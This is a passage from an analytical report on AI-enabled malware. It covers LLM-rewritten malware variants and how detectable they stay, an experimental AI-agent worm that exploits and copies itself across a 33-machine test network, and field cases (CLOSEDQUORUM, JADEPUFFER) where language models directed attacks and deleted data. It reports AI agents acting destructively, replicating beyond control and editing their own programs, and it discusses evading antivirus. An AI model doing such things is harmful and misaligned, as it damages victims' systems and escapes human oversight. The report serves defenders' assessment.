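| Exeinfector | 230 | 72.0% | 40.7% | 75.0% |
| RansomWar | 1,377 | 65.7% | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Fungus | 2,266 | 73.6% | 63.2% | 31.5% |
| Dexter | 2,661 | 83.0% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Babuk | 3,910 | 71.8% | 70.3% | 30.0% |
| HiddenVNC | 4,959 | 76.5% | 64.7% | 75.0% |
| Conti | 8,031 | 65.3% | 63.7% | 19.6% |

The paper's summary reports reductions in detection of 31% for a simple program and 10 to 15% for three more complex ones, meaning percentage points in each case. The detailed results show a similar reduction for a fourth complex program. For Babuk and Conti, the average detection rate fell by less than two points. Even after the largest reduction, about 40% of the engines flagged the average variant, so a company using several engines would probably have caught many of the variants.

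To test whether a variant still worked, the researchers ran it in a sandbox and recorded its calls to Windows. They found the longest series of calls that occurred in the same order in the variant and the original, and calculated

score = length of the shared series / number of calls in the original

If the original made the calls A, B, C, D and the variant made A, X, B, D, the shared series would be A, B, D and the score would be 3/4. Extra calls such as X did not lower the score. The researchers counted a variant as working if it scored at least 0.96. Among variants with lower detection rates, the share that met this threshold ranged from about 20% for Conti to 86% for a program called RedPetya.

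The average detection rates in the table include variants that failed this test. Some of the apparent success at evading antivirus engines therefore came from programs that no longer worked as intended, and an engine that stops flagging a broken virus is not necessarily wrong.

The variants also needed human help. One of the researchers spent 13.67 hours fixing errors so that the programs would compile, or about 80 seconds per variant. This would not be much work for a criminal who wanted a few new versions, but a replicator spreading on its own would have nobody to do it. If only a fraction f of its copies worked, each working copy would have to make more than 1/f copies for the population to grow. At Conti's rate this would be

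1 / 0.196 ≈ 5.1

copies, compared with about 1.2 at RedPetya's rate. These figures are optimistic, because they come from variants that a person had already repaired. Errors could also accumulate over generations if each copy rewrote its parent's code.

For comparison, Akil and colleagues ran Malguise, an existing tool that modifies compiled malware without a language model, on four of the programs. VirusTotal's engines flagged Malguise's single variant of Fungus slightly less often than Codestral's average variant, but flagged its variants of the other three programs somewhat more often. The researchers called their own improvement marginal.

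The researchers tried three learned classifiers. Two of them, including MalConv, flagged none of the ten original programs, so they could not be used to measure evasion. The third, Malgraph, flagged four. One strategy produced variants of Babuk that evaded Malgraph 91% of the time, but in 15 of the 24 combinations of program and strategy, no variant evaded it.

### How much the variants differ

*The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how many different programs a language model can produce, which a lower detection rate does not show. It used Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model from Anthropic. In each of 200 runs, Claude wrote a small data-stealing program from a description rather than from existing malware. The program had four parts: one to find files, one to encrypt them, one to send them to a server, and one to combine the other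 three. It did not copy itself, and the researchers ran it only in an isolated environment with artificial files.

Separate instances of Claude wrote tests for the first three parts, and an ordinary program tested the finished combination. If something failed, the model received the error and tried again. The researchers analysed only code that passed, and no human had to repair it. Claude did much better than Codestral, but its task was also easier, because writing a few hundred lines from scratch is simpler than changing thousands of lines of somebody else's code without breaking them.

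In the first 100 runs, the researchers described only what the program had to do. In the other 100, they also told Claude to make its code different from earlier versions and gave it a record of how those versions worked. They compared all 4,950 pairs of programs within each group, using two measures.

The structural distance compares how two pieces of code are built. The researchers converted each one into a tree, in which a loop might be a node with the instructions inside it as branches. They then found the smallest number of nodes they would have to insert, delete or relabel to turn one tree into the other:

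structural distance = smallest number of changes / nodes in the larger tree

If the trees had 80 and 100 nodes and the conversion took 38 changes, the distance would be 0.38.

For the semantic distance, they used UniXcoder, a neural network that converts source code into a vector, or list of numbers. Similar code should produce vectors that point in similar directions. For vectors u and v, the distance is

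semantic distance = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 0 if they point in the same direction. Despite its name, this measure does not involve running the code. It depends on what UniXcoder treats as similar.

| Part of the program | Structural, task only | Structural, told to vary | Semantic, task only | Semantic, told to vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
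| Encrypting | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Sending | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Combining the parts | 0.085 | 0.38 | 0.025 | 0.14 |

Claude varied its code considerably without being asked, except in the part that combined the others. The instruction to vary had its largest effect on that part, raising the average structural distance from 0.085 to 0.38. It also changed which algorithms Claude used. Without the instruction, 89 of the 100 encryption routines followed the same general design. With it, only 31 did, every routine was unique, and the most similar pair had a structural distance of 0.26. A metamorphic engine like Evol's could replace machine instructions with equivalent ones but could not have chosen a new encryption algorithm.

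The instruction to vary also made some parts more alike. In the second group, 99 of the 100 sending routines divided the data into chunks and 92 used the same encoding, so their average semantic distance fell. Most followed one of two overall designs. A hundred variants from a language model may therefore contain far fewer independent ideas.

The researchers also tried to sort the variants with a clustering program, which looks for dense groups of similar items. Antivirus companies use similar methods to group new samples into families. The program classified 88% to 93% of variants as outliers for three of the four parts in the second group when it compared their structure. It put all the variants of three parts into a single cluster when it used semantic distance. Hortea and colleagues considered this a problem for defenders, because UniXcoder could no longer distinguish different designs.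 But a defender who only wants to recognise the family doesn't have to tell its members apart. It would be more useful to know whether harmless programs would also fall into the cluster, but the clustering experiment did not include any.

### What stayed the same in every variant

Hortea and colleagues then looked for signatures, which were sequences of up to ten tokens (units of code such as names and symbols) that many variants shared. For the sending part and the combining part, one signature matched all 100 variants in each group. The other parts needed at most three signatures for the first group and two for the second. Since every complete program included a combining part, a single signature could detect every program in either group.

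The signatures worked because the experiment fixed how the four parts connected, so that they would work together and the tests would run. The combining part loaded the others by fixed file names and called their routines by fixed names, with the same arguments in the same order. Claude could change how the encryption worked, but not the names the rest of the program used to call it.

Hortea and colleagues described this variation as "wide but shallow" and concluded that signatures remain effective against malware of this kind. But the researchers required Claude to keep the names, so the result does not show that it would have preserved them if given the choice. Hortea and colleagues also warned that a program without these fixed connections might be harder to detect, but did not test one. Akil and colleagues similarly barred Codestral from changing the program's shared variables or the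 way other routines called the one it was rewriting.

It is also unclear how often the signatures would produce false positives. The researchers excluded sequences made up entirely of the programming language's own words and symbols, but this is a weaker safeguard than testing the signatures on harmless programs.

Hortea and colleagues deliberately left out behavioural detection, so their experiment provides no evidence of how well it would have worked. Every variant had to find files, encrypt them and send them away, however it did so, and a monitor on the victim's computer might have recognised that sequence in all 200. It might also have flagged a backup program, which does much the same things.

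### The cost and size of the engine

Hortea and colleagues estimated that a working program cost $0.41 when they gave Claude only the task and $0.73 when they also told it to vary the code. These figures assume a discount for text repeated between requests; without it, the costs were $0.44 and $1.16. The estimates also seem to cover only the requests that produced code, not those that produced tests, so the true costs would be somewhat higher. Most of the extra cost of variation came from the record of earlier versions, which the researchers had to resend with new requests. Retries added little, since 63 of the 100 programs Claude was told to vary passed without any.

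These costs are trivial for an attacker who wants a new version every day. Even Securitysuite's pace of about two versions a day would cost less than $2 a day at $0.73 per version. A different version for every victim would be harder to justify, because each would cost four to seven times what pay-per-install services charged per computer in the most expensive countries, and a packer can produce a new file for almost nothing.

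A replicator that carried its own model would not have to pay for a hosted one or risk losing access to it. Hortea and colleagues tested seven small models that could run locally, with between 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters, asking each to write only the part that finds files. The five smallest never succeeded, and the second largest succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. The largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, produced scripts that passed the tests in 126 of 2,480 attempts (5.1%).

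The Qwen scripts had an average structural distance of 0.45, higher than Claude's, but many contained stray text or called routines that did not exist. Such errors count as variety in distance measures, so a high score is meaningful only if the programs work. For this reason, Hortea and colleagues tested Claude's code before comparing it.

At two bytes per parameter, even the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes up 3 gigabytes, about 1.5 million times as much as Dark Avenger's two-kilobyte Mutation Engine. A copy of that size would be slow to transfer and easy to notice. The experiment did not test any models between this one and Claude. Codestral, which took up 12 gigabytes in the LLMalMorph study, ran on a server with one consumer graphics card. A replicator might be able to run such a model on some of the machines it reached, but not on most ordinary computers.

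### One-off scripts in real intrusions

Attackers can also benefit from language models without self-rewriting malware, by asking a model for a new tool before or during an attack, using it once and discarding it. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* describes an intrusion on 3 June 2026 in which an attacker logged in to a company's server with stolen credentials and ran a script to list the users and computers on its network. The script's title ended with the words "FULLY FIXED", which suggests that the attacker had repeatedly sent errors back to a chatbot. The script tried five ways to find the network's main server, one of which still contained a placeholder name, and produced a neatly formatted report.

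This script was new, so no hash or signature from an earlier sample could have matched it. But its behaviour was familiar, because any script that lists users has to request the list from the same Windows service. Huntress reconstructed the script from Windows logs. The attacker also used two existing tools during the intrusion, one of them a legitimate program for copying files quickly. Huntress sells this kind of monitoring, and one intrusion it investigated can't show how many others went unnoticed.

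In another case, in early 2026, a ransomware group used a script to keep access to a server for more than a week. IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* concluded that a language model had probably written the script. Comments in the code called it "polymorphic", but it could not change itself. The attackers may have had a separate program that gave each new copy different names and settings, which IBM noted was already standard practice. IBM considered the script mediocre and was more concerned that attackers could now replace their tools so easily that investigators would find it harder to link separate attacks to the same group.

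In both cases, a person chose the target and the method, and the model saved time. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, similarly observed in November 2026 that attackers who use AI to break into systems were mostly exploiting known flaws, but faster and on a larger scale (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*).

### A survey of 405 samples

Reports of individual cases give little idea of how common such malware is. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched records from the company's customers' computers for 405 malware samples with some connection to AI. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (Unit 42, 2026) reports that only 12 (3%) appeared in the records. The company's product raised an alert for all 12. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files companies used to test their own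 defences, or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product.

The 12 samples also had little to do with self-rewriting code. Eight were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that a language model probably helped to write. (Unit 42's text mentions seven, but its list of files has eight.) Their author compiled them within six days in January 2025. Several of the others qualified only because attackers disguised them as AI software or distributed them with AI-themed bait. The most widespread was a fake recipe application that reached more than 50 organisations. It had a valid signature, so static detection did not flag it at first, but its publisher was unusual and its entropy was close to the maximum. Unit 42 concluded that AI had changed how people wrote this malware but not how it behaved.

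Detecting 12 out of 12 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a product missed a fifth of such samples, and each detection were independent, the probability of catching all 12 would still be

0.8¹² ≈ 7%

Eight of the samples shared most of their code, so the detections were not independent. Unit 42 belongs to the company that sells the product, and its data covers only that company's customers.

Unit 42 published the survey in August 2026, but its records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025. They end in the month Google identified PROMPTFLUX, and they predate Claude Opus 4.6, the first known samples of HONESTCUE, and the intrusions that Huntress and IBM described.

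A more basic problem is that Unit 42 searched for the samples by their hashes, so the search would have missed any version that a language model had rewritten for a particular victim. The survey can show that 393 particular files did not turn up on customers' computers during those seven months, but not how often variants of them did. To estimate that, Unit 42 would have to search for something the variants shared, such as their behaviour or their requests to a language model.

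## AI agents that choose new methods as they spread

PROMPTFLUX could request new code from Gemini every hour, but its author had fixed its methods of spreading, which were removable drives and shared folders. Conventional worms have the same limitation. WannaCry, which encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, spread through a single flaw in Windows. A patch had been available for months, and the worm could not use the flaw on patched computers. A worm can carry several attacks, but patching every flaw they use still stops it.

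A worm containing an AI agent could look for a different way into each computer. In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that they had built such a worm and tested it on an isolated network.

### How the worm chose its methods

The worm consists of a language model and a program around it, which the researchers call a harness. The model, released in 2025, is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. The researchers did not identify it or train it further. It runs on a single graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory.

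Earlier evaluations had found models of this size too weak to attack networks or copy themselves. The models lost track of long tasks and retried attacks that had already failed. Guan and colleagues suspected that such models could make good enough decisions but lacked knowledge, so their harness gave the model relevant information at each step and kept a record of what the worm had found.

For each target, the agent repeatedly proposes a plan, checks it against earlier failures, carries out one action and summarises the result. If several actions in a row make no progress, the harness makes the agent try a different idea about how the target might be vulnerable. If the agent reaches its step limit, it moves on to another machine. This counts as adaptation because each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones, whereas a conventional worm would work through the same list on every machine.

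Once the agent controls a machine, it installs a copy of the worm there, and the copy looks for its own targets. A copy on a machine without a suitable GPU sends its requests to a model running elsewhere.

### Fifteen runs on 33 machines

The test network had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers and simulated devices such as a printer and a camera. Some had published flaws in particular software. Others had general weaknesses that differ from one machine to the next, such as a default password or a badly written web page. In each of 15 runs, a single copy of the worm started with no information about the network and spread for seven days without human help. The researchers checked the machines directly instead of relying only on the worm's logs.

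| Stage | Average number of machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identified the flaw | 31.3 | 95% |
| Agent gained full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| New copy started | 20.4 | 62% |

The paper also states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, not by 33. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations, and the average run reached 5.1.

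According to the paper, 44% of individual attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. However, its results for the separate machines add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34%. The higher figure may leave out attempts in which the agent never identified the flaw. It identified the flaw in 82% of attempts, and the success rate among those would be

337 / (0.82 × 996) ≈ 41%

which would account for most of the difference.

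The worm reached most of the network despite these failures because it could try again. When one copy gave up on a machine, another could attack it later and might take a different approach. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, the probability of at least one success in three attempts would be

1 − 0.56³ ≈ 82%

Some machines were much harder to take over than others. The worm succeeded in all 15 attempts on one machine, but in only 10 of 222 attempts on the four hardest combined. Repeated attempts probably helped most on machines of medium difficulty.

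In about two thirds of the failed exploitation attempts, the agent had found the right flaw and a suitable technique but wrote faulty code to carry it out. Once it had identified the flaw, it succeeded about as often against general weaknesses (55%, averaged over machines) as against published flaws (52%). This is some evidence that it could work out an attack without a ready-made one to copy.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on these machines (61%). It looked up the flaws in a library of public information, which included instructions for exploiting two of them. The worm could therefore use new methods without a new model, but only after somebody had published the flaw and the information had reached the worm.

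### Conditions that favoured the worm

Every machine in the test had at least one flaw that the worm could exploit, and every machine could reach all the others. No antivirus or other defensive software was running, and nobody tried to stop the worm.

A real network would also contain machines with no exploitable flaw. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable and the worm attacked every machine equally often, its success rate per attempt would fall from 34% to 3.4%, and it would need about 30 attempts for each success instead of three. The true number might be higher, because the worm returned most often to machines it had failed to compromise. It might be lower if a better model could quickly recognise machines it couldn't exploit.

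Replication depended on the researchers' help. The agent often made mistakes when installing the worm on unfamiliar systems, so Guan and colleagues built tools that packaged the program, installed it and started the copy. With these tools, the agent copied the worm to 88% of the machines it had taken over. The agent still had to solve problems that the tools did not cover, such as missing software, but the result does not show that it could have written a working replication routine on its own.

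The main runs also did not test whether the worm could supply its own computing power. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so all copies shared them. In a separate test, they gave the agent full access to machines with GPUs. In 22 of 32 attempts (69%), it installed the model and started a copy that used it. A copy that relied on a model elsewhere started in 30 of the 32. Guan and colleagues warned that a worm starting with only one GPU might spread more slowly than theirs.

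The researchers left out polymorphic code and all other means of concealment, partly to limit misuse. So the worm's attacks differed from machine to machine while its program stayed largely the same, the reverse of a polymorphic virus. The paper reports no runs with a conventional worm on the same network, so its results don't show how many of the 33 machines a long fixed list of attacks would have reached.

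### What new copies inherited

Each new copy received its parent's program and information about which machines remained. Copies also shared the passwords they found, so one could log in to a machine with a password another had just discovered elsewhere.

An accident showed how much shared information could matter. The researchers mistakenly packaged administrator passwords for the test machines with the worm in one run, which they excluded from their results. The agent found the passwords and shared them, and the worm spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped every copy except one they had overlooked. It still had the passwords and started a second rapid wave.

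Guan and colleagues' worm appears to meet the inheritance condition for natural selection, which polymorphic viruses do not, though they don't discuss natural selection. A copy of the worm can pass on discoveries that helped it spread. Unlike in biological inheritance, a discovery also reaches copies that are not descended from the one that made it. Some copies also edited their own program after failures, without being instructed to, and any copies they made afterwards would presumably inherit the edits.

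Selection among random changes would be far too slow to explain the worm's success. The worm went through 5.1 generations in seven days, or one about every 1.4 days. At that rate, the 31,500 generations that *E. coli* needed to evolve the ability to feed on citrate would take about 118 years. The worm instead adapted within the lifetime of a single copy, as the agent read the result of one attempt and changed the next. The test lasted only a week, on 33 unchanging machines, which is too short to show whether this adaptation is open-ended.

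### CLOSEDQUORUM and JADEPUFFER

Security companies have also reported malware and attacks outside the laboratory in which a language model chose the next step. Two cases from 2026 went further than the earlier scripts and decoy code, but neither report describes a worm.

*The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), a report from the security company Cisco Talos, described CLOSEDQUORUM, a Windows program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Such a program normally receives orders from a server that the attacker controls. CLOSEDQUORUM is designed to consult up to four commercial language models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) instead. Each model votes on what to do next, and the program carries out the action with the most votes.

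The models choose from a limited set of actions. These can combine into a very large number of sequences, like the parts of 1260's decryptor, but a defender only has to recognise the individual actions. The program may adapt to a limited extent, since the models can respond to circumstances. Its range of methods still seems much closer to scripted variation than the worm's does, because the worm's agent could write new code for each target.

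Fetterman worked out the design from the program's code. The public version had placeholders where the keys for the AI services should have been, so Talos never observed a complete run. Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) stressed that nobody had confirmed its use in an attack. But Talos connected the developer to posts on criminal forums, which suggests the program was more than an academic exercise. The program would be harder to disable than PROMPTFLUX because it can keep running when one of its AI services has a problem, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026).

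JADEPUFFER provides better evidence of adaptation during an actual attack. The security company Sysdig gave this name to an attacker whose commands it had captured. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) concluded that a language model had carried out a complete ransomware operation. The attacker entered one server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords and other secrets, and then attacked a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, and then deleted whole databases. It displayed the encryption key once but never saved it, so paying the ransom could not have restored the records.

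When a step failed, the attacker responded to the specific cause. It once created an administrator account but could not log in. Thirty-one seconds later it sent 15 lines of code that replaced the account, and the next login worked. Clark considered this much too fast for a person to read the error, find the cause and write a fix. The attacker sent more than 600 distinct pieces of code in a short period. Many had comments explaining the purpose of each action, which people rarely write in code they intend to use once.

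It is unclear how much a person had decided beforehand, because Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions and did not know where the agent had obtained the password for the database server. Somebody may have chosen the victim and supplied the password. Clark found none of the individual techniques new or sophisticated, so the attack is evidence that an agent can combine and correct known methods, not that it can invent new ones. Brandefense (2026), another security company, noted that the case rests on a single vendor's report. That vendor, Sysdig, sells products for detecting attacks like this one.

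### What stays constant in an AI replicator

The flaw a conventional worm exploits is one of its most useful invariants for defenders, because patching it protects against every copy, but an agent can look for another flaw. The analyst firm Forrester therefore advised defenders, in *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical*, to stop assuming that attackers' methods will remain stable. The worm and the field cases still suggest several other features that copies of an AI replicator would share. Guan and colleagues identified some of them, and the rest are inferences from how the systems work.

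The closest equivalent to a polymorphic virus's constant body is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. All copies of the worm used the same weights, which must be in a GPU's memory while the model runs. A scanner could in principle recognise them there, as it recognises a decrypted virus. But legitimate users run the same public model, so flagging the weights alone would cause false positives, much like flagging every packed program. Most infected machines would not contain the weights, since only 5 of the 33 test machines represented computers with suitable GPUs. An attacker could also switch models.

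The worm's program also stayed the same apart from occasional edits, so an ordinary signature could probably have detected it. A later version might use its model to rewrite the program for each copy. Defenders would then have to look for whatever the program's parts still needed to work together.

The need for computing power would be harder to remove. Each target required hundreds of requests to the model, and a replicator can send them only to a GPU it has taken over or to someone else's service. Guan and colleagues estimated that 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs had shipped in four years, most of them large enough to run their model. Recent ones cost roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each, so their owners may notice days of unexplained use. Infected machines without a GPU must also keep contacting a machine that has one, which produces traffic that defenders can look for or block. If one GPU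 becomes unavailable, the worm can redirect requests to another, so defenders would have to cut off all of them.

A replicator that uses a commercial service, as PROMPTFLUX did, needs no GPU but depends on the provider. Guan and colleagues avoided such services to show that providers could not stop their worm. They noted that a future worm could use both GPUs and commercial services, stealing keys to the services as it spread.

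The worm also left consistent traces on the network, including connections on unusual ports (the numbered channels that network programs use) and systematic reuse of passwords across machines. Its failures may be even more useful for detection, because an agent that learns by trial and error makes its errors on machines whose owners can record them. Of the 996 attempts, 659 failed. A series of different failures on many machines looks unusual, even though a single failed login does not. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, which discusses an earlier espionage campaign, similarly argued that such intrusions become visible in the pattern of behaviour over time and across systems. A more capable model would make fewer mistakes, but it would still have to probe unfamiliar machines to learn how they respond.

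An agent also has to read the text it finds. In sessions weeks apart, JADEPUFFER reacted to text planted on its target in a way that Clark thought required understanding the text. Defenders might therefore be able to expose or mislead an agent with planted text that a conventional worm would ignore. Clark also suggested using the agent's comments to work out its aims, though an agent doesn't have to write any.

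This reasoning and probing takes time. The worm needed about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, whereas WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of computers within days. The number of infected machines at first grew by about the same amount each day, not exponentially, as it would have if every copy had spread as fast as its parent. This may be because more copies had to share a fixed supply of GPUs, but Guan and colleagues do not give this explanation. A worm that gained a GPU with every few machines it infected might accelerate.

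### Doubts and replies

*'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) reported that not all experts saw cause for panic. One doubt is whether such a worm could get past real defences. "They do weird stuff, and that can trigger security defences," Lahav said in The New York Times' *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). The test network had no defences to trigger, so the experiment cannot show whether they would stop the worm. HotHardware's *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers* argued that existing detection methods should still work, because the worm relies on publicly known flaws. This is plausible when the agent follows published instructions, but less so when it exploits general weaknesses and has to write its own code.

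In answers on their website, Guan and colleagues agreed that defenders could detect the prototype, but said it left traces because they had chosen not to hide it. They added that an attacker could use the same reasoning ability to plan ways to avoid detection, though they did not test this. They also accepted that the worm was slower than conventional ones and that even a basic division of the network into separate parts would substantially limit its reach. They think better models and hardware will give defenders less time to respond. Lahav also expected AI to improve, so the two sides disagree more about the present danger than about the future.

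Halstead and Righetti (2026) argued in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that the main obstacle to a large worm is developing an "elite exploit", an attack that needs no action by the user, gives extensive control of the machine and works on widely used software. The 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti estimated that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems, but better security has since made this much harder.

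Guan and colleagues answered that most real attacks use known flaws and configuration mistakes, so a worm doesn't need to discover anything new. The two arguments are compatible, because known flaws may be enough for a worm to spread slowly through a badly maintained company, while a worldwide outbreak within days would probably still require an elite exploit.

AI may also remove that obstacle. Halstead and Righetti surveyed 17 to 21 cybersecurity experts and forecasters per round between July 2025 and January 2026. They asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. The median expert answered 2031 and the median forecaster 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because models, particularly Anthropic's Claude Mythos, became much better at developing exploits in 2026.

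*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) warned that self-sustaining agents outside anyone's control could be extremely difficult to detect and counter, but called this threat more speculative than the misuse of AI by people. The worm experiment is some evidence that an agent could sustain itself on stolen computers, but not that it would be hard to detect, because the researchers did not try to hide theirs.

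David Lie, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who reviewed the paper but did not help build the worm, called the work a "wake-up call" in Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. Lie also noted that AI can help defenders find and fix the same flaws. In the experiment, defenders would have had to fix different problems on 33 machines, including reused passwords and faulty settings for which no software company issues a patch.
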